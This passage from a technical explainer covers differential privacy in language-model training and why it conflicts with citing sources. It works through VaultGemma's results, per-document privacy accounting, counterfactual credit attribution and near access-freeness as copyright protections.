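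A check that takes less computation requires the developer to save the weights at regular intervals. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each from the recorded documents, and compares the results with the saved weights. If the developer had secretly used other text in 5% of the intervals, an auditor who repeated 60 of them would miss it less than 5% of the time. Tiny differences between chips can change the results slightly even when the records are accurate, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance, which a developer might exploit. The auditor also sees the documents for those intervals, unless the work takes place inside a sealed system.

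Even a complete proof covers only the text the developer fed to the model, so it wouldn't reveal that some of that text paraphrased a pirated novel.

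## Differential privacy and its conflict with citation

A hashed identifier hides a document's name, but the model can still repeat what the document says. Differential privacy protects the contents too, by limiting how much any one record in the training data can change the probability of any output. A model trained this way behaves almost as if it had been trained without that record. This conflicts with citation, because a model can't reliably name a document unless training on it changed the model's output substantially.

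### What the guarantee means

Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Write M for the training procedure, D for the training data, and D′ for the same data without one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, including a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, and then add at most δ. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 22,000 at ε = 10, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the factor alone doesn't hold.

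The guarantee also covers whatever people do with the finished model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance, meaning that no later calculation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Neither a cleverly worded prompt nor a membership test can get around it. If a test wrongly flags 1% of texts that weren't used in training, then at ε = 2 it can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of those that were.

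The 7.4% limit applies to every possible test, including those not yet invented. In Ertan and colleagues' experiments on models trained without any such protection, the average test found only about 5% of the texts, which is below that limit, but the best test found up to 20%.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Private training usually modifies this in three ways:

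1. The software calculates the gradient of each example separately. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to length C. This is called clipping.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total.
3. An accounting program keeps track of how much each step could reveal about an example, and converts the total into ε for a chosen δ.

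For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the change to the weights is proportional to

(1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient and the noise has a standard deviation of σC. If thousands of examples push the weights in the same direction, their combined effect is much larger than the noise. A push from a single example is about the same size as the noise and mostly disappears in it. Choosing the batches at random adds further protection, because an observer can't tell which steps used a particular example.

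Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a batch size of about 518,000 sequences, 100,000 training steps, a σ of 0.614, and the use of 2,048 of Google's own chips. The training data was the 13-trillion-token mixture Google had used for its Gemma 2 models. The resulting guarantee was ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

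The table compares its test scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues judge the model's overall quality to be comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of Gemma 3's lead over it probably comes from Gemma 3's newer design. The loss is greatest in general knowledge, which is expected because an obscure fact may appear in only a few documents.

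The researchers also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested did so for some passages.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of private pre-training. The researchers asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the individual claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data but about twice as large. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though it predates the Wikipedia articles in question. VaultGemma made up facts as well as leaving out ones it had failed to learn.

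### Sequence, document or owner

Differential privacy protects individual records, and the developer decides what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture contained some documents up to seven times. The guarantee counts each copy separately.

If k sequences come from the same document, leaving out the document means leaving out all k. The factor e^ε then applies k times, so the guarantee for the document weakens from ε to about kε, and δ grows as well. For a one-sequence document with seven copies, VaultGemma's ε of 2 becomes 14, and the factor rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

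Citation training makes this much worse. Active indexing, the method that gave Huang and colleagues their best citations, expanded the training text about eightfold. If the memo about the Leeds plant originally filled one sequence, it would fill about eight after this expansion, raising ε to 16 and the factor to nearly nine million.

The developer could instead treat the memo and everything generated from it as one record, and clip their combined gradient. That would keep ε at 2, but training on the extra practice material would have little more effect than training on the memo alone. The software would also have to track practice questions that draw on several documents, because each belongs to more than one record.

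Even this might not protect Orla Keane, the finance director, whose name may appear in fifty other memos. To protect her, the developer would have to treat everything that mentions her as one record. The unit matters to copyright owners too. With a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence, a newspaper with 50 marked articles has a combined ε of at least 100, which puts no practical limit on what a test could detect. The marks might still work, unless the noise hid them.

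### Why a private model can't name its source

Suppose the developer gives each document a random eight-digit identifier. A model that had never seen the memo could name it only by luck, with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Now apply the definition, taking S to be the models that answer a given question with the memo's identifier, counting the randomness in the answer as well. At ε = 2,

P(model names the memo) ≤ e² × 10⁻⁸ + δ ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ + δ

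That is about one chance in 13.5 million, and a δ as small as VaultGemma's makes almost no difference.

The same inequality gives the ε that a working citation system would need. If q is the probability of a lucky guess and p is the probability that the trained model names the document, then

ε ≥ ln((p − δ) / q)

Huang and colleagues' model named the right scientific paper in about a third of its citations. For a model to name the memo even 30% of the time, with δ negligible, ε must be at least

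ln(0.3 / 10⁻⁸) = ln(30,000,000) ≈ 17.2

At that level, the guarantee gives the rest of the memo no useful protection. A model that would otherwise have had a one in 30 million chance of revealing the board's lowest price could reveal it every time without violating the guarantee.

Constrained decoding seems to help. If the software limits the model to 100,000 known identifiers, the chance of a lucky guess rises to 10⁻⁵, and the required ε falls to

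ln(0.3 / 10⁻⁵) = ln(30,000) ≈ 10.3

But the citations now depend partly on the list, which the differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover. The memo's identifier is on the list only if the memo was in the training data, so anyone who sees a list of titles learns which documents the corpus contains. Even if the developer keeps the list secret, each citation reveals one entry.

The table extends the calculation to other identifiers, with δ set to zero.

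| Identifier | Chance of a lucky guess | Highest chance of naming it at ε = 2 | ε needed to name it 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit hash | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 43.2 |
| Random eight-digit number | 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 17.2 |
| One of 100,000 on a list | 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.3 |
| Title that a model could guess one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.1 |

The last row is the exception. A private model could cite "Copenhagen" for a question about Copenhagen, because a model that had never seen the article might guess that title. The citation might help a reader, but for the same reason it would be almost useless as evidence that the developer trained on the article.

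This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so neither a larger model nor a better training method can avoid it. A private model can still learn facts that many documents share. In the bridge example, five articles gave the closing date, and leaving out any one of them hardly changed the model's answer. But each identifier belongs to only one article, so the model could learn that the bridge closed on 3 March and still be unable to name Publisher A's report.

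In practice, private models may learn much less than the inequality permits. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, in 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared only once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The link between a document and a random code is just as arbitrary as these facts. The test probably exaggerates the difficulty, though, because private training works better with large batches and this dataset was tiny.

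### Privacy for uncredited documents only

Differential privacy conflicts with citation because it limits how much any document can affect the output, including documents the model cites. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) proposes a weaker condition, counterfactual credit attribution. It allows the output to depend to any degree on documents the system credits, but requires that any document it doesn't credit have almost no effect.

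More precisely, let S be a set of documents and let A be a system that produces an output together with a list of credited documents. For each document i, one of two things must be true. Either A always credits i, or its results when it doesn't credit i are close to the results it would give if i were missing from S:

A(S), given that i is not credited ≈ A(S without i)

Two probabilities are "close" if each is at most e^ε times the other plus δ. The condition is ordinary differential privacy when the system never credits anything, and it holds automatically when the system always credits everything, although the credits are then useless.

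A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, shows how the condition can work. It separates two groups of points with the line that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Only the points at the edge of the gap determine where the line goes. If the machine credits those points, an uncredited point makes no difference, so ε and δ are both zero. Livni and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of yes-or-no classification tasks, a learner needs to credit only a small number of examples, and that this number grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. They don't study systems that write text.

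The condition can let a system state a fact that appears in several documents without crediting any of them. In the bridge example, leaving out one article lowered the chance of the right date from 90% to 89%, and so raised the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 11%, a factor of only 1.1. A system with ε = 0.1 could therefore state the date and credit none of the five articles, even though it depends on them heavily as a group. Livni and colleagues note that the support vector machine meets a stricter condition, under which leaving out any group of uncredited examples changes nothing. A publisher would want a condition closer to this one.

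### From single tokens to whole answers

*Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) was the first paper to apply the condition to language models. It covers only documents that a system receives after training, such as those in a retrieval database. Applying the condition to training would produce one list of credits for the whole model, whereas Cohen and Zhang want credits for each answer. They leave the harder problem of crediting training documents for individual answers to future work.

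Cohen and Zhang prove that even if each token satisfies counterfactual credit attribution, the whole text with the combined credits may not. Their counterexample has one document and texts of two tokens, each either a or b. Ordinary differential privacy does carry over from tokens to whole texts, with the privacy loss adding up across tokens.

The first token is a with a small probability, say 1%, and b otherwise. The document has no effect on this choice, and the system gives no credit for it. The second token depends on the first:

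- After a, a system with the document writes a and credits the document half the time, and writes b without credit the other half. A system without the document always writes b.
- After b, both systems write a. The system with the document always credits it.

Each step satisfies the condition perfectly, with ε and δ both zero. After a, the uncredited token is always b, exactly as it would be without the document. After b, the system always credits the document, so the condition doesn't apply. The complete texts have these probabilities:

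| Text | With the document | Without the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aa | 0.5%, credited | 0% |
| ab | 0.5%, not credited | 1% |
| ba | 99%, credited | 99% |

When the system has the document but doesn't credit it, the text is always "ab". Without the document, the text is "ab" only 1% of the time. These probabilities differ by a factor of 100, so ε for the whole text must be at least ln(100) ≈ 4.6. Making the first "a" rarer increases the factor without limit.

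However, the missing credit itself reveals how the text began. The example also casts some doubt on whether the condition measures the right thing, because the document hardly affects what this system writes.

Another approach, which Cohen and Zhang call retrofitting, is to leave an existing model unchanged and use separate software to add the credits. The software can query the model any number of times but can't inspect its internals. It must not change the model's choice of words or credit documents much more often than necessary. Cohen and Zhang prove that, when δ is zero, the number of queries required can grow exponentially with the length of the output. An output of 100 tokens could require around 10²⁷ queries.

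The proof uses models that write random strings of zeros and ones. For one secret string, the document slightly changes the odds of the next digit. Finding that string by questioning the model is like guessing a password. But software that assigned credit correctly would credit the document noticeably more often for prompts that begin like the secret string. Anyone could then use the credits to work out the string digit by digit. The software must therefore do work equivalent to guessing the password.

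This is a worst case, and ordinary models may be easier. Someone who can look inside the models in the proof can easily assign credit. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether allowing a positive δ, or small changes to the text, would solve the problem. They are more troubled that the condition requires the software to credit the document a fixed share of the time, even though the document changes these models' output by a practically undetectable amount. They suggest that the definition may be wrong.

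### Near access-freeness

Copyright law allows a model to learn facts and ideas from a book, so a rule designed for copyright can be looser than differential privacy. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose near access-freeness. It compares a model p with a "safe" model that never had access to a copyrighted work C. For every prompt x and output y, it requires

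p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

A model that has never seen a book is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage from it. In Cooper and colleagues' test on unseen books, no 50-token passage, apart from some widely copied text, had a probability above about 10⁻¹⁶. With k = 10, a model that had seen the book could reproduce such a passage with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹³.

One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in half, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add to one. If only one model has memorised a passage, the other model's low probability for it will normally keep the combined probability low. Unlike private training, this doesn't require noise.

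Vyas and colleagues stress that their condition is not meant to protect privacy. It limits only what the model outputs, so the weights could still contain the whole training set. It also allows small leaks, which don't matter for a novel but can matter a great deal for a secret. Suppose a bidder is choosing between 1,000 possible prices for the Leeds plant. A random guess is right one time in 1,000, but with k = 10 the condition would allow the model to give the right price every time.

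*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* shows that near access-freeness can fail for copyright too. A training method could file each work under a description of its ideas and return the work whenever a prompt matches that description. Given a prompt that matches a book, one half-model always returns the book, while the other has never seen it but gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each text leaves zero for everything except the book, and scaling then raises the book to 100%. A user who knows only the book's ideas therefore gets a word-for-word copy. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because k is enormous for that prompt, but it shows that the method can't be relied on for every prompt. A small fixed k isn't enough either, because a user can extract a little from each of many prompts and put the pieces together.

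The paper's alternative borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product without seeing the original. It considers how likely a user would be to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. If that probability is at most β for each work, and the developer trains the model with differential privacy, the chance that the user copies any work is at most about

e^ε × N × β

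where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data gives access to, and δ is negligible. With ε = 2 and 10,000 works, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of about one in seven million. The paper conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve something like one in a million or one in a billion, but nobody can check this, not even the user.

The proof also requires that at most one item in the training data derives from any given copyrighted work. A review that quotes a novel would break this rule if the novel was also in the data. According to the paper, such a dataset is feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items, but "hopeless" for training a large model from scratch.

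### Whether copyright can be reduced to privacy

According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that copyright cannot be "reduced to privacy". Limits on the influence of each document are too strict, because they also restrict fair use and the use of facts and works out of copyright. They are also too lenient when passages from a protected work appear in many other documents, since removing any one document then changes little.

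*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* accepts both criticisms but calls the claim they attack a straw man. It aims to find conditions sufficient to prevent copying, even if they also rule out some lawful uses. This answers the charge of strictness fairly well, but answering the charge of leniency is harder and requires a dataset with almost no overlap.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to research on memorisation. It distinguishes "thin" from "thick" copyright protection. A news report that mainly conveys facts has thin protection, which covers little more than verbatim copying. A novel has thick protection, which can extend to its characters and plot even when the wording differs. A single value of ε or k does not reflect this difference.

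Haviv and colleagues also deny that extracting a text proves that the model contains a copy in the legal sense. They reason that an encrypted file nobody can open is arguably not a copy, and that researchers who extract a book often have to supply part of it first. They want copyright assessments to focus on the output. Their argument is stronger for an attack that feeds the model passages from *The Great Gatsby* than for the songs in GEMA's case against OpenAI, which simple prompts were enough to extract.

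### Citing public text and protecting private text

A developer that wants both citations and privacy could first train the model in the ordinary way on published text with identifiers, then train it on private text with differential privacy and no identifiers. The manufacturer, for example, could start with a model that cites the trade press and train it further on company memos. The model would pick up the company's vocabulary and routines, but the Leeds memo would have little effect on what it wrote.

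*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) already describes the private half of this design, fine-tuning a code-completion model on private code with differential privacy. The private stage might not damage the citations much. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in how well it remembered articles from its original training, though they didn't test citations.

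The design depends on sorting the documents correctly. The Leeds memo was on the open web for a weekend, and a crawler might well have classed it as public, in which case differential privacy would not protect it. Sinha and colleagues warn that using differential privacy only for fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal data in its original training.

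Under differential privacy, the private text may also contribute little. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent for the model to have seen. Without differential privacy, the share of correct claims it made about those topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. Livni and colleagues prove something similar for classification. If a task can't be learned under differential privacy from private examples alone, adding them doesn't greatly reduce the number of public examples a learner needs.

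A company that wants answers from particular memos would therefore need retrieval, which can have its own privacy protection. Tang, Wang and colleagues describe a system that answers the question separately from each retrieved document and counts the words in those answers. It passes only the most common words to the model, and only if a noisy test shows that they are clearly more common than the rest. Changing a single document then makes little difference. But the words come from many documents, so this system can't cite any one of them either.

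Citations from the public half could also mislead. Suppose the model learns from hundreds of invoices that the company gets 12% off its steel. It has identifiers only for published text, so it might cite a trade magazine's article on steel prices as the source of that figure. A reader would then mistake a leaked secret for published information and credit the magazine with something it never printed.

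In theory, the split design satisfies counterfactual credit attribution, but only if the system credits all the public text for every answer. The guarantee doesn't show whether the one article cited under an answer influenced that answer.

The greatest danger for a copyright audit is that the developer decides what counts as private. It could put a pirated archive in the private half, where the books would have no identifiers and most attempts to extract them, or to test whether the model was trained on them, would fail because of the noise. The developer could still truthfully say it had used the strongest known privacy protection. An inspector could check a sample of the private half, but would have to read some of the text the design was meant to protect.
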